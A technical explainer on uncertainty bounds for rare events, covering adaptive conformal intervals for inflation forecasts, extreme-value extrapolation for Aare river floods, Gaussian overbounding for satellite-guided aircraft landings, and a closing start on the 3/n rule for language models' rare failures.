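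The forecasting model also mattered. Oancea repeated the comparison with a simple linear model, whose errors were typically about half as large as the decision trees'. With the linear model, the regime-aware method covered 90.1% of outcomes and the strongly adaptive method 89.1%, so the gap shrank from more than two percentage points to one. Decision trees can't predict values outside the range of their training data, so in countries where inflation had never been so high, their forecasts probably stayed much too low throughout the surge. A forecaster in that position would do better to replace the model before trying a more elaborate way to calculate intervals.

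### Outcomes that arrive late

A forecaster who predicts inflation a year ahead has to wait a year to find out whether the interval missed, and makes eleven more monthly forecasts in the meantime. Oancea repeated the test at longer horizons and gave the methods each outcome only when a real forecaster would have seen it.

| Steps ahead | Regime-aware | Fully adaptive | Strongly adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
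| 1 | 89.0% | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 87.3% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| 12 | 84.2% | 82.2% | 78.6% |

At twelve steps, the split and rolling methods had the best interval scores, ahead of all the methods that adapt. The regime-aware method produced some infinite intervals, up to 17% of them on one series. Oancea left these out of the average scores, so the regime-aware method's average looks better than it should.

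El Halabi and Brandt explain part of this pattern. With a delay of τ steps, the update becomes

α(t+τ) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

For τ = 12 and monthly data, this amounts to twelve separate updates, one for each calendar month. January's level, for example, depends only on earlier Januaries. Each update uses only one outcome a year, so the limit on the long-run gap is twelve times as large. With a starting level of 0.10 and γ = 0.05, the paper's version of the limit after 500 forecasts is 0.04 without a delay and 0.46 with the 12-month delay.

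Late information is more useful when errors stay correlated for longer, so El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the memory of the errors. If each error has a correlation φ with the one before, they define the memory as −1/ln φ steps, the time in which the correlation fades to 37%. For φ = 0.95, this is about 20 steps. In their simulations, a fast learning rate worked best when the delay was much shorter than the memory. Once the delay was as long as the memory, the best rate fell sharply, often to the lowest they tried, because the old misses were by then only weakly related to the outcome the interval had to cover.

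The ratio of delay to memory was a good predictor of interval scores for correlated errors of this kind. It was less useful when only the volatility persisted, and it didn't predict overall scores well when the data switched between regimes. The ratio was still useful for deciding when to stop scaling intervals by current conditions. In the volatility simulations, scaling by current volatility began to make scores worse once the delay was about as long as the memory. For example, if the economy has two regimes and a 95% chance of staying in the present one each month, the chance that it will be in the other regime twelve months from now is (1 − 0.9¹²)/2, or 36%, so current volatility is a poor guide to the width of a year-ahead interval.

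### A regime that isn't in the record

Similarity weights can help only if the record contains something similar. The three regime probabilities in Oancea's model add up to one, so the model must treat even an unprecedented month as some mixture of the three regimes. The retrieval method of Heurich and colleagues always returns the k nearest past errors, however distant they are.

Suppose a forecaster has 60 errors, all from calm months, and the standard deviation of the errors then triples. The largest of the 60 is typically about 2.4 times the calm-month standard deviation, and an interval of that half-width now covers only 58% of outcomes. Lowering the level or changing the weights can't produce a wider finite interval, because both only select from the errors in the record. To reach 90% coverage, more than three-quarters of the intervals would have to be infinite until large errors entered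 the record. PID control avoids this limit by changing the width directly. Dividing errors by their predicted size can also avoid it, but only if the model has learned which conditions come before large errors.

A forecasting model that accounts for regimes doesn't remove the problem either. Lu, Findling and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty*, combined such a model with adaptive conformal inference. For US unemployment, their 90% intervals covered 89.3% of outcomes, the best result among five forecasting models. But they point out that the coverage guarantee doesn't apply within each regime, and that the intervals take time to adjust after a sudden change.

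Detecting new conditions is easier than knowing how large the errors will be. To estimate the frequency ratio, Oancea trains a classifier to tell recent months from older ones. If the classifier separates them easily, the record is probably out of date, and Oancea suggests that central banks monitor its accuracy as an early warning. A bank could then widen its intervals by judgement or tell readers that they are less reliable than usual. But the classifier uses only the inputs to the forecast, and new conditions don't always make forecasts worse. Until some outcomes arrive, the bank has no errors from the new regime to use in setting the width.

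## River floods beyond the calibration record

A river authority might want an upper bound on tomorrow's flow that the river will exceed only once a century. With one forecast a day, the miss probability is about 1 in 36,500. The conformal rule needs almost that many past errors, which take a century to collect, and few rivers have such a record. In *Comprehensive space–time hydrometeorological simulations for estimating very rare floods at multiple sites*, Viviroli, Sikorska-Senoner and colleagues (2022) had 16 to 85 years of daily flow data from gauges in the Aare basin, which covers about 43% of Switzerland. Safety assessments for dams and nuclear plants need estimates for floods with return periods of 1,000 to 100,000 years, where a 1,000-year flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any given year.

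Pasche and colleagues developed extreme conformal prediction for records too short to give a finite conformal interval and applied it to one-day-ahead forecasts of the Aare's flow. Their method fits a curve to the largest past errors and extends it beyond the record.

Prediction intervals for floods beyond the calibration record require an assumption about errors that nobody has seen. Suppose two rivers have the same error distribution, except that on the second river 1 error in 10,000 is enormous. A record of 1,000 errors from the second river has a 90% chance of containing no enormous errors, so a forecaster usually can't tell which river the record came from. A bound that fails less than once in 10,000 days on the second river must be larger than those enormous errors, however large they are. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin,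 2026) states that there is no information in regions without data, so any guarantee there needs further assumptions.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small values. One of its main results resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. Take any distribution that meets some weak conditions, choose a high threshold u, and look only at the values above it. The amounts by which they exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

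P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how fast the tail falls. If ξ is positive, the tail is fat and follows a power law, as with the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has ξ = 1/3. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), which is the limit for normal errors. If ξ is negative, the excess has a largest possible value.

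If a share ζ of errors lies above u, the level that errors exceed with a smaller probability p is

Q(p) = u + (σ/ξ) · [(ζ/p)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(ζ/p) when ξ = 0. Suppose the threshold is 10, 5% of errors exceed it, and the scale is 2. For p = 1/1,000, ζ/p is 50. With a shape of 0.2, 50^0.2 is 2.19, so the level is 10 + 10 × 1.19 = 21.9.

| Shape | Exceeded once in 100 | Once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 |
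|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| 0 | 13.2 | 17.8 | 22.4 |
| 0.2 | 13.8 | 21.9 | 34.7 |
| 0.4 | 14.5 | 28.9 | 65.1 |

The four shapes give similar values in the first column, where a forecaster might have some data, but in the last column the highest is almost four times the lowest.

The shape is hard to estimate because only the errors above the threshold can be used. With k independent exceedances, the standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k. A record of 1,000 errors has 50 above the threshold, so if the true shape is 0.2, the standard error is 0.17. A 95% range then runs from about −0.13 to 0.53, which covers most of the table. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take a record of about 11,500 errors.

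### A margin for the estimate

Extreme conformal prediction starts with a model that predicts a high quantile of tomorrow's flow. The forecaster then collects the model's errors on days not used in training, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest errors, and calculates how much to add to the next forecast.

Using the best estimate of that amount would be risky. In the example with 1,000 errors and a shape of 0.2, the estimated once-in-10,000 level is 34.7, with a standard error of about 13. If the estimate were one standard error too low, the bound would fail about once in 1,000 days, ten times as often as intended.

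Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. Let α₁ be the chance that this upper end falls below the true quantile, and let α₂ be the share of errors above the true quantile. If the next error is independent of the record, the chance that the bound holds is at least

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂),

so the forecaster chooses α₁ and α₂ to make this product equal to 1 − α. For a bound that may fail once in 10,000 days, both could be about 1 in 20,000.

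That requires a confidence level of 99.995%, which makes the margin very large. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the bound in the example is about 110, more than three times the best estimate, and errors would exceed it about once in three million days. With 5,000 errors, half the number required by the conformal rule, the bound typically falls to 71. These figures are rough, because estimates of extreme quantiles are skewed and a normal approximation is unreliable almost four standard errors from the centre.

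The ordinary conformal rule is usually a better choice than extrapolation when it gives a finite answer. A record of 1,000 errors is just long enough for the rule to give a finite once-in-1,000 bound. That bound is the largest error in the record, typically about 23.5 in this example, while the extrapolated bound would be about 43.

The ordinary conformal guarantee is also exact for exchangeable errors, but Engelke and colleagues note that the guarantee for extreme conformal prediction is only asymptotic and needs further assumptions. Coverage approaches the promised level as the record grows, the threshold rises and the number of errors above it increases, but the guarantee doesn't specify how close it is for a particular record. The product rule is exact, so the approximation comes from the confidence interval, which has its stated confidence only if the generalized Pareto curve fits the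 tail.

### Forecasting the Aare

The forecasting model for the Aare is a neural network that Pasche and Engelke introduced in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (2022). It first estimates a moderately high quantile of the next day's flow from the preceding days' data. A second network is then trained on the days when the flow exceeded that quantile, to estimate how the scale and shape of the excess depend on recent conditions. Pasche and Engelke suggest limiting the shape to between −0.5 and 0.7 to keep training stable, and they consider it reasonable in many applications to keep the shape constant and vary only the scale.

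The resulting bound rises after heavy rain and falls in dry weather, unlike the fixed flood levels that engineers use to design dams. A miss therefore doesn't have to be a major flood. If a thunderstorm doubles a low flow overnight, the river may exceed that day's bound and still stay well within its banks.

The model already extrapolates, so the conformal step is meant to correct errors in that extrapolation. The correction is useful because flexible models can behave arbitrarily where they have no training data. Engelke and colleagues cite findings that AI weather models do worse than physical models on record-breaking events.

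Testing such a bound takes a long time. Over 10,000 days, or 27 years, a correct once-in-10,000 bound is expected to fail once. A bound that failed three times as often would still have a 20% chance of failing at most once in that time. Engelke and colleagues describe tail calibration, a check that focuses on outcomes above a high threshold. It uses more of the data than a count of misses at the most extreme level, but it can't test the part of the tail that no outcome has reached.

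The years used for training and calibration also matter. Schulte (2015), in *A 2600-year history of floods in the Bernese Alps, Switzerland*, reports that gauge records in that region go back only about 100 years, and that many include a period with few floods, from 1937 to 1967. Pasche and colleagues trained and first calibrated their model on years that overlap with this period. If large forecast errors were also rare in those years, the fitted tail would be too thin.

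### Misses on the flood side

A flood forecaster cares much more about flows above the interval than below it, but the ordinary conformal guarantee limits only the total number of misses. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* shows how unevenly the misses can fall. In one experiment, the data had fat tails and were strongly skewed towards low values. The aim was 90% coverage, with 5% of outcomes above the interval and 5% below.

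| Method | Coverage | Misses below | Misses above | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 3.02 |
| Ordinary conformal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.29 |
| Separate rule for each side | 91.1% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.63 |

The ordinary interval met its overall target, but nearly all its misses were on one side, at almost twice the intended rate for that side. River flow is usually skewed the other way, so the misses in a river forecast would tend to be floods. Applying the conformal rule separately to each side fixed this by making the interval 15% wider. The guarantee for each side is exact if the data are exchangeable. A forecaster can also allow a different miss rate on each side, such as 1% above the interval and 9% below it.

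The paper handles changing data by applying adaptive conformal inference to each side separately, and proves that both miss rates approach their targets in the long run. The method works poorly for very rare events. Suppose the target is one miss in 1,000 days and the learning rate is 0.005, the rate in the paper's simulations. A miss lowers the level from 0.001 to about −0.004, and each day without a miss raises it by only 0.000005. The bound is infinite while the level is negative, which would last more than two years.

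### Choosing the threshold

The generalized Pareto distribution is accurate only above a high enough threshold, but raising the threshold leaves fewer errors to fit. For example, the tail of the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a shape parameter of 1/3 in the limit, but at the level that 5% of errors exceed, it curves as if the parameter were about 0.21. Extending that curve to the level that one error in 100,000 exceeds gives 29, whereas the true value is 48. Starting from the level that 0.5% of errors exceed gives 45, but leaves a tenth as many errors to fit.

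A forecaster can't choose the threshold by picking the best fit, because each threshold selects a different set of errors, so the scores aren't comparable. Pasche and Engelke note that statisticians usually try a range of thresholds and look for one where the estimates are stable. The confidence interval is then calculated as if that threshold were correct, so it doesn't account for the chance that it's wrong.

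### Several large errors from one flood

High water often lasts for days, so a model that misjudges a flood may make several large errors in a row. If each flood contributes three large errors that carry little more information than one, 250 exceedances are only about as informative as 83 independent ones. In the example with 5,000 errors, a correct margin would then raise the once-in-10,000 bound to about 94, from the 71 that a forecaster would calculate by treating the errors as independent. One remedy is to keep only the largest error from each flood, although the forecaster must then calculate separately how often floods occur.

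### A changing climate

The size and frequency of extreme floods may also be changing. SLF's *How often will 100-year floods occur in future?* (2026) describes simulations based on hourly data from 384 rivers in Switzerland and Austria. In these simulations, the peak flow of a 100-year flood in the Alps rises by 5–15% by the end of the century, and floods of today's 100-year size could come every 45 to 80 years. Earlier studies had suggested that Alpine floods might decline or stay the same, because they used daily averages, which hide short bursts of heavy rain.

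When the data change over time, Pasche and colleagues offer a version of their method that gives more weight to the errors most relevant to the present when estimating the tail. If the weights halve with every 20 years back in time, an 85-year record is equivalent to only about 52 years of equally weighted data.

Weighting can also move the bound in the wrong direction. SLF projects that in mountain regions moderate floods, such as two-year floods, will become smaller while the largest floods grow. Most of the recent exceedances come from moderate floods. If forecast errors shrink as these floods do, a weighted fit could lower the bound just as the risk of an extreme flood rises.

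A small loss of coverage also matters more at extreme levels. Losing one percentage point hardly matters for a 90% interval, but it would make a bound meant to fail once in 10,000 days fail about once in 100 days.

### Floods with other causes

When we extrapolate from a fitted tail, we assume that the largest floods will arise in much the same way as other large floods. Viviroli and colleagues tested a different approach for the Aare, generating 289,000 years of artificial weather and running it through models of snow, soil, rivers and lakes. At several sites below Lake Biel, the simulated floods agreed well with statistical extrapolations of the observed ones up to return periods somewhere between 100 and 1,000 years, but were larger than the extrapolations at longer return periods.

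The simulations include effects that a short record may barely show. For example, Lake Biel holds back much of the water in the largest floods, so flows just below it don't follow the same pattern as those upstream. The ten largest simulated floods at the basin's outlet came from very different combinations of rain, snowmelt and timing. But the weather generator has to produce storms heavier than any on record, so this approach still extrapolates, though from rainfall instead of river flow.

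Some causes of floods are absent from both the flow record and the weather simulations. Farshi, Ballmer and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of the flood hazard of the Nuclear Power Plant KKG*, studied what would happen at a plant on the Aare if earthquakes broke dams upstream. They used four scenarios because the size of the resulting flood wave can't be estimated from past river flows.

If a dam failure that would flood the site has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, it adds only 1% to the failure rate of a bound meant to fail once in 1,000 years. But a bound meant to fail once in a million years would fail eleven times as often as intended, even if the forecaster had estimated the tail of ordinary floods perfectly.

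## Satellite navigation for landing aircraft

An aircraft can descend through cloud towards a runway using satellite signals to work out its height. On the most demanding of these approaches in common use, the pilot must see the runway by 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground or climb away. Until then, nobody on board knows how wrong the calculated position is. The receiver computes a protection level, which is a bound on its position error, and compares it with the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the procedure. The vertical alert limit here is 35 metres. If the protection level is larger than that, the pilot can't use the satellites for vertical guidance, even if the actual error is small.

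A protection level is a prediction interval with an extremely small miscoverage level. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues give the international requirement for a precision approach in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*. The chance that the true position stays outside the bound for more than six seconds must be at most 2 in 10 million during an approach, which they take to last 150 seconds.

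### From satellite distances to a protection level

The receiver measures its distance, or range, to each satellite. Errors in the satellite's clock and orbit, delays in the atmosphere and reflections from nearby surfaces all make the measured range slightly wrong. The vertical position error is a weighted sum of these range errors:

e = s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + … + sₙεₙ,

where the weights s depend on where the satellites are in the sky. If the range errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviations σ₁ to σₙ, then e is also normal, and

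σ² = s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + … + sₙ²σₙ²,

protection level = K × σ.

For a risk of one in ten million, K is 5.33, according to the standard for aircraft receivers quoted in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues, 2025). Suppose eight satellites each have a weight of plus or minus 0.71 and a range error with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. Then σ is 3 metres and the protection level is 16 metres. The protection level stays within the 35-metre limit as long as σ is below 6.6 metres.

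The multiplier is right only if the errors still follow a normal distribution more than five standard deviations out. Under the rescaled Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, 0.27% of errors pass that point, or one in 370. Adding eight independent errors of this kind lowers the rate only to about 0.1%, because a single very large error can push the sum past that point.

### Widening the normal curve

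In 2000 Bruce DeCleene proposed a way to keep the simple formula without believing that the errors are normal. Engineers replace the actual error distribution with an overbound, a normal distribution wide enough for its tails to dominate the real ones. If F(x) is the actual probability of an error of at most x, and F_O(x) is the same probability under the overbound, the requirement is

F_O(x) ≥ F(x) for x ≤ 0,

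F_O(x) ≤ F(x) for x > 0.

At every distance from zero, on either side, the overbound must put at least as much probability further out as the actual distribution does.

The overbound can be far wider than a fitted curve. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example in which 90% of errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre and 10% have a standard deviation of 10 metres. The overall standard deviation is 3.3 metres. Multiplying it by 5.33 gives a bound of 17.6 metres, which 0.8% of the errors would exceed. The narrowest normal overbound that Li and colleagues found has a standard deviation of 8.72 metres, which raises the bound to 46.5 metres.

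Even a normal curve with a standard deviation of 8.72 metres is slightly too narrow. The wide part of the mixture has a standard deviation of 10 metres, so the mixture's tail eventually rises above the curve's. This happens at about 37 metres. Only one error in 50,000 is larger than that, so a modest sample may not reveal the problem. Errors would exceed the 46.5-metre bound about three times in ten million instead of once.

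The same problem affects real data, because any normal curve eventually falls below a fatter tail. Engineers therefore check the inequalities only up to a quantile somewhat beyond the required risk. A more careful approach sets aside a small probability P for errors of any size, even infinite ones, and overbounds only the rest. With n error sources, the probability that the sum is unbounded can then be as high as nP, and the protection level becomes infinite if this exceeds the allowed risk. For 20 sources and a risk of one in ten million, P must be below one in 200 million. Trilles and colleagues report that engineers rarely use this approach, since few records are long enough to verify such a small P. Engineers often assume instead that the overbound holds out to infinity.

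### Why the bounds must add up

A bound on the position error can fail often even when each range error exceeds 5.33 of its stated standard deviations no more than once in ten million times. Suppose the position error is the sum of two range errors, each equally likely to be +5σ or −5σ. Neither ever reaches 5.33σ, so both meet that requirement. The formula gives a protection level of 5.33 × √2 × σ, or about 7.5σ. But on half of all approaches the two errors have the same sign, and the position error has a magnitude of 10σ, which exceeds the protection level.

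Overbounding rules this out by comparing the distributions at every distance, not just at one quantile. DeCleene proved that the property then survives addition, provided that the errors are independent and that all the distributions are symmetric with a single peak at zero. The proof replaces one error at a time. Let X and Y be two errors and O an overbound of Y. The symmetry of Y and O makes it possible to write the change in the cumulative probability at z as

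F_{X+O}(z) − F_{X+Y}(z) = ∫₀^∞ [F_Y(y) − F_O(y)] · [f_X(z + y) − f_X(z − y)] dy,

where f_X is the density of X. The first bracket is never negative, because O overbounds Y. If z is negative, z + y is closer to zero than z − y is. A symmetric density with one peak is at least as high there, so the second bracket isn't negative either. Replacing Y with O can therefore only add probability below z. The same argument works for the upper tail, and then for replacing X with its own overbound. Multiplying an error by its weight stretches both distributions equally, so it preserves the inequalities.

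The errors of ±5σ have no normal overbound, because half of them are at −5σ and a normal curve centred on zero always has less than half its probability at or below −5σ. Other errors that are asymmetric or have several peaks may have normal overbounds, but the sum of those overbounds can be too narrow for the sum of the errors.

### Lopsided errors

Real range errors often have a bias, and their distributions may be asymmetric or have several peaks. A paired overbound deals with this by using two distributions, L on the left and R on the right, such that

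F_L(x) ≥ F(x) ≥ F_R(x) for every x.

This property survives addition with no assumption about shape. Only independence is necessary, along with making L and R mirror images so that satellites can have negative weights. With normal curves centred on −b and +b, the protection level becomes

K × σ + |s₁|b₁ + |s₂|b₂ + … + |sₙ|bₙ.

The biases add up in full, whereas independent random errors partly cancel. In the earlier example with eight satellites, a bias of 0.75 metres on each range would add 4.2 metres to the 16-metre protection level.

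Normal curves work poorly as pairs, because R must have a heavier right tail than the actual errors and also a lighter left tail. A normal curve can usually meet both conditions only if it is shifted far to the right. One remedy is to let the curve's total probability slightly exceed 1, for example 1.0025, which loosens the condition on the unneeded side. For a sum of 20 errors, the excess compounds to about 5%, so the receiver's target risk must be about 5% smaller.

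The two-step method, which Juan Blanch and colleagues published in 2018, reduces the shift further. It first finds a pair of bounds that are symmetric and single-peaked but not necessarily normal. It then uses DeCleene's inequalities to cover only the outer half of each with a normal curve. The intermediate pair meets the conditions of the proof, so the final bounds can be added.

Maliet and colleagues compared the methods on five days of range errors from a reference station in Toulouse. They divided each error by the standard deviation that the receiver standard assigns to it. The median GPS error was 0.23 units from zero, but paired normal curves needed a bias of 4.9 units and the two-step method needed 1.6. For Galileo, the European satellite system, the median was 0.16, and the biases were 1.6 for paired normal curves and 0.2 for the two-step method.

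They also calculated how much protection levels must grow if engineers keep DeCleene's simple inequalities but drop the assumptions of symmetry and a single peak. At a multiplier of 5, increasing the standard deviation by 26% is enough for 20 error sources, and by 84% for 100. These are upper limits, so a better proof might lower them. On the Toulouse data, this method usually gave a larger standard deviation than the two-step method, but it is much easier to apply and check.

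### Why conformal intervals don't add up

A conformal interval has the same weakness as the single-quantile check. It controls how often errors fall outside the interval, but not how they are distributed inside it or how far outside they fall. Suppose two independent errors are each zero 90% of the time and 10 metres otherwise. The interval from zero to zero covers each error 90% of the time. Adding the two intervals gives the same interval, but it covers the sum of the errors only 81% of the time.

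*Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual fix, dividing the allowed risk among the n errors and then adding the interval widths. The resulting interval is valid even for dependent errors, but it is very wide. With ten equally weighted satellites and normal errors, each interval may fail once in 100 million, so it must reach 5.73 standard deviations (σ). The ten add up to 57.3σ, compared with 5.33 × √10 × σ, or 16.9σ, for the sum of overbounds. Setting each interval by the conformal rule would also require almost 100 million past errors per satellite.

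An engineer could instead apply a conformal bound directly to the position error, by dividing each past position error at a reference station by the σ that the receiver calculated at the time and ranking the results. This avoids the addition and allows for changes in satellite geometry. It still requires about ten million errors for a risk of one in ten million, and the guarantee would hold only if errors in aircraft were exchangeable with errors at the station.

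### Satellite faults and ionospheric storms

An overbound describes errors while the equipment works properly. A satellite with a faulty clock is in a different regime, and its range error can grow without limit. Engineers don't try to cover such errors with a wider curve. They assume a rate for each kind of fault and build a monitor to detect it. The risk from that fault is

probability of the fault × probability that the monitor misses it while the position error is dangerous.

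Advanced receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (ARAIM) is a method for aircraft receivers that use several satellite systems. The receiver recalculates its position with each suspect satellite left out. If the results disagree by too much, it raises an alarm. It also makes the protection level large enough to allow for faults too small to trigger the alarm.

*Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses fault rates recommended by a joint US and European working group. Under these rates, each satellite has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty during an approach, and a whole constellation has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A monitor could still meet a target of one in ten million if it missed one in 1,000 dangerous faults when constellation faults were the only danger, or one in 2,000 when single-satellite faults were the only danger and 20 satellites were in view.

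This division makes the problem much easier to check. Thirty satellites pass through more than six million 150-second periods a year, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 implies about 63 faulty periods a year, and a much higher rate would soon be apparent from the record. The rate for a whole constellation is harder to verify. It implies about 53 minutes of faults a year, so a single five-day fault would equal more than 130 years of faults at that rate.

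Some faults affect many satellites. Between 28 May and 2 June 2002, an incorrect ionospheric correction caused errors of up to 16 metres on several GPS satellites for single-frequency receivers. ARAIM receivers use two frequencies, which lets them measure most of the ionospheric delay directly.

Aircraft with single-frequency receivers can use satellite-based augmentation systems, in which ground stations monitor the signals and broadcast corrections and error bounds. The ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, delays the signals by an amount that can change sharply during a solar storm. The bound therefore includes an allowance for disturbances that the stations might not have sampled. A table gives the size of this allowance based on how far away the stations are and how evenly they surround the location. When a network detects a storm, it can keep aircraft safe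 by raising the bound or withdrawing the service in the affected area, though either step reduces availability.

### The cost in availability

Wide overbounds can make the service unavailable even when the actual errors are small. Researchers have therefore looked for bounds that are narrower than a normal curve but can still be added together.

In *Principal Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed Error Bounding*, Yan, Zhong and Hsu (2023) fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the errors, a narrow one for most of them and a wide one for the rest. They built the overbound mainly from the narrow curve in the middle and the wide one in the tails. They tested it on a year of data from two reference stations near Minneapolis and 57 minutes of data from Hong Kong. In Hong Kong, the average vertical protection level was 78% lower than with the two-step method. For satellites high in the sky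 over Minneapolis, whose errors had no marked fat tails, the methods gave similar results, and an ordinary normal overbound was simpler. A bound with a generalized Pareto tail, like the one in the river case, was tighter in the tails, but nobody had proved that it still holds when errors are added together.

Yan and colleagues later simulated a day of ARAIM service at 288 locations worldwide. They took satellite clock and orbit errors from three years of GPS and Galileo data and assumed normal distributions for the remaining errors. The table shows the share of the Earth where the protection level was below 35 metres for at least the stated fraction of the day.

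| Required availability | GPS, normal | GPS, principal Gaussian | GPS and Galileo, normal | GPS and Galileo, principal Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 96% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| 95% | 15% | 89% | 0% | 63% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 4% |

With both constellations and normal overbounds, the service was unavailable 46% of the time, because Galileo's errors had such fat tails that their normal overbounds were very wide. Having two constellations also means guarding against more combinations of faults, but this can't explain most of the loss. With the principal Gaussian bound, which allowed for the same faults, the service still operated normally more than 92% of the time, compared with 95% for GPS alone.

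Earlier simulations found that GPS and Galileo together could support these approaches worldwide. One of them assumed a standard deviation of 0.96 metres for Galileo's clock and orbit errors, much less than the overbound of the recorded errors. The new simulation suggests that the result depended on that assumption. With either bound, availability is well below 99.5% over most of the Earth, although adding more constellations might help.

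Li and colleagues combine two curves differently, using a Cauchy distribution in the middle and a normal one in the tails. The Cauchy distribution (a Student t with 1 degree of freedom) has extremely fat tails, but its sharp peak matches the many small errors in a fat-tailed record. On the left, the overbound uses whichever of the two cumulative curves is lower, and on the right it uses whichever is higher. A short straight section joins the two curves so that the density still has only one peak.

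The middle of the error distribution matters even though the risk lies in the tails, because when tails are thin, a very large sum of errors usually comes from several moderately large errors at once. A bound that overstates moderate errors therefore also overstates the sum.

Li and colleagues tested the bound for symmetric errors on simulated data from the mixture with standard deviations of 1 and 10 metres. Vertical protection levels were 15% lower on average than with a normal overbound. For asymmetric errors, they used one hour of data from urban Hong Kong. Protection levels were 21% lower than with NavDEN, an earlier bound built in discrete steps, and almost 48% lower than with the two-step method.

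These reductions may not carry over to aircraft. Li and colleagues used a receiver on the ground and chose satellites low in the sky, whose signals bounce off buildings, to get a record with fat tails. The record contains 4,562 errors, but the protection levels are for a risk of one in a billion. Both new bounds still rely on a normal curve far out in the tail, so they reduce the protection levels without providing evidence about errors that rare.

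### What a safety record can show

To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a bound failing on an approach is no higher than p, we need about 3/p independent approaches without a failure. For a probability of one in ten million, that is 30 million approaches. A reference station that runs all year covers about 210,000 periods of 150 seconds, so it would need over 140 years to collect 30 million. A hundred stations would collect that many in less than two years, but their errors are not independent because they share many of the same satellites and the same ionosphere.

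The simulation with 288 locations produced no failures in 41,472 combinations of place and time. Even if the combinations were independent, this would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 14,000.

Comparing each error with its protection level gives more information than counting failures. If errors are normal and the stated standard deviation is correct, the largest of a million errors is typically about 4.9 standard deviations, or 92% of its protection level. If the largest is only half its protection level, the overbound is much wider than it needs to be at that point in the tail, but assuming the same margin for errors ten times as rare is still an extrapolation.

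Rare errors also keep appearing as the record grows. In one group of satellites in the Minneapolis data, the largest error was 7.12 metres in one month and 8.64 metres over the year, an increase of 21%. For normally distributed errors, twelve times as much data would typically raise the maximum by 10–15%. A single maximum is weak evidence, but a bound set after the first month would have been based on data that did not yet include the year's largest error.

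The one-in-ten-million figure therefore rests on records of ordinary errors, a proof that the bounds on those errors can be added together, assumed fault rates, and tests of the monitors. A mistake in any of these could matter more than sampling noise, and a long record without failures may not reveal it.

### Bounds that depend on conditions

A single overbound for all conditions must be wide enough for the worst of them. Liu and colleagues train a neural network to give a separate normal overbound for each situation. In city streets, for example, the network uses the satellite's direction, height in the sky and signal strength. Training penalises the network both for violating the overbounding inequalities and for making the bound wider than necessary.

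The benefit depends on how well the conditions predict the error. For reflected signals in a city, the range between the lower and upper protection levels was 83% narrower than with a fixed two-step bound. For ionospheric errors recorded in Hong Kong during severe storms between 2020 and mid-2025, it was about 70% narrower than with the table-based method that augmentation systems use. For errors from the lower atmosphere, which were already nearly normally distributed, the improvement over the two-step method was only 6%.

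These results are for a risk of one in 1,000, but landing requires one in ten million. In the standard setup, Liu and colleagues enforce the inequalities at 100 evenly spaced quantiles, so the most extreme are near the 1st and 99th percentiles. The guarantee extends to the values between these quantiles only under further assumptions. They also checked the bounds by dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation and pooling the results. A bound that was too narrow in one rare situation could pass this test, just as a method with good marginal coverage can have poor conditional coverage.

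Cameras can also guide a landing. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to locate runways in aerial images and conformal prediction to put a margin around each detected location. They also introduced a score that combines detection accuracy with conformal coverage. They see this as a step towards certifying machine learning for aircraft.

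A camera-based landing system that relied only on ranking past errors would need images from about ten million independent approaches to meet the same risk target as satellite navigation. Thousands of images from one approach wouldn't count as thousands of independent errors, because they share a runway, a camera and the weather. The system's developers would also have to show that the calibration images represent the airports, seasons and lighting that aircraft will encounter, and provide a separate way to detect a dirty lens or a failed camera.

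A camera could be useful with a much weaker guarantee if it only monitored satellite navigation. At the assumed rate of constellation faults, it would be allowed to miss one dangerous fault in 1,000, and the conformal rule gives a finite bound at that level from 999 past errors. But the guarantee is an average over all approaches, and pilots depend on satellite guidance most in low cloud and fog, when a camera is least reliable.

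## Predicting a language model's rare failures in deployment

A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT, that writes text in response to a prompt. Its developer can test it on thousands of prompts, but users may send billions. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen every day once the model is in use.

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). It falls to 5% when np is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. This gives the rule from the satellite case. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as

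3/n.

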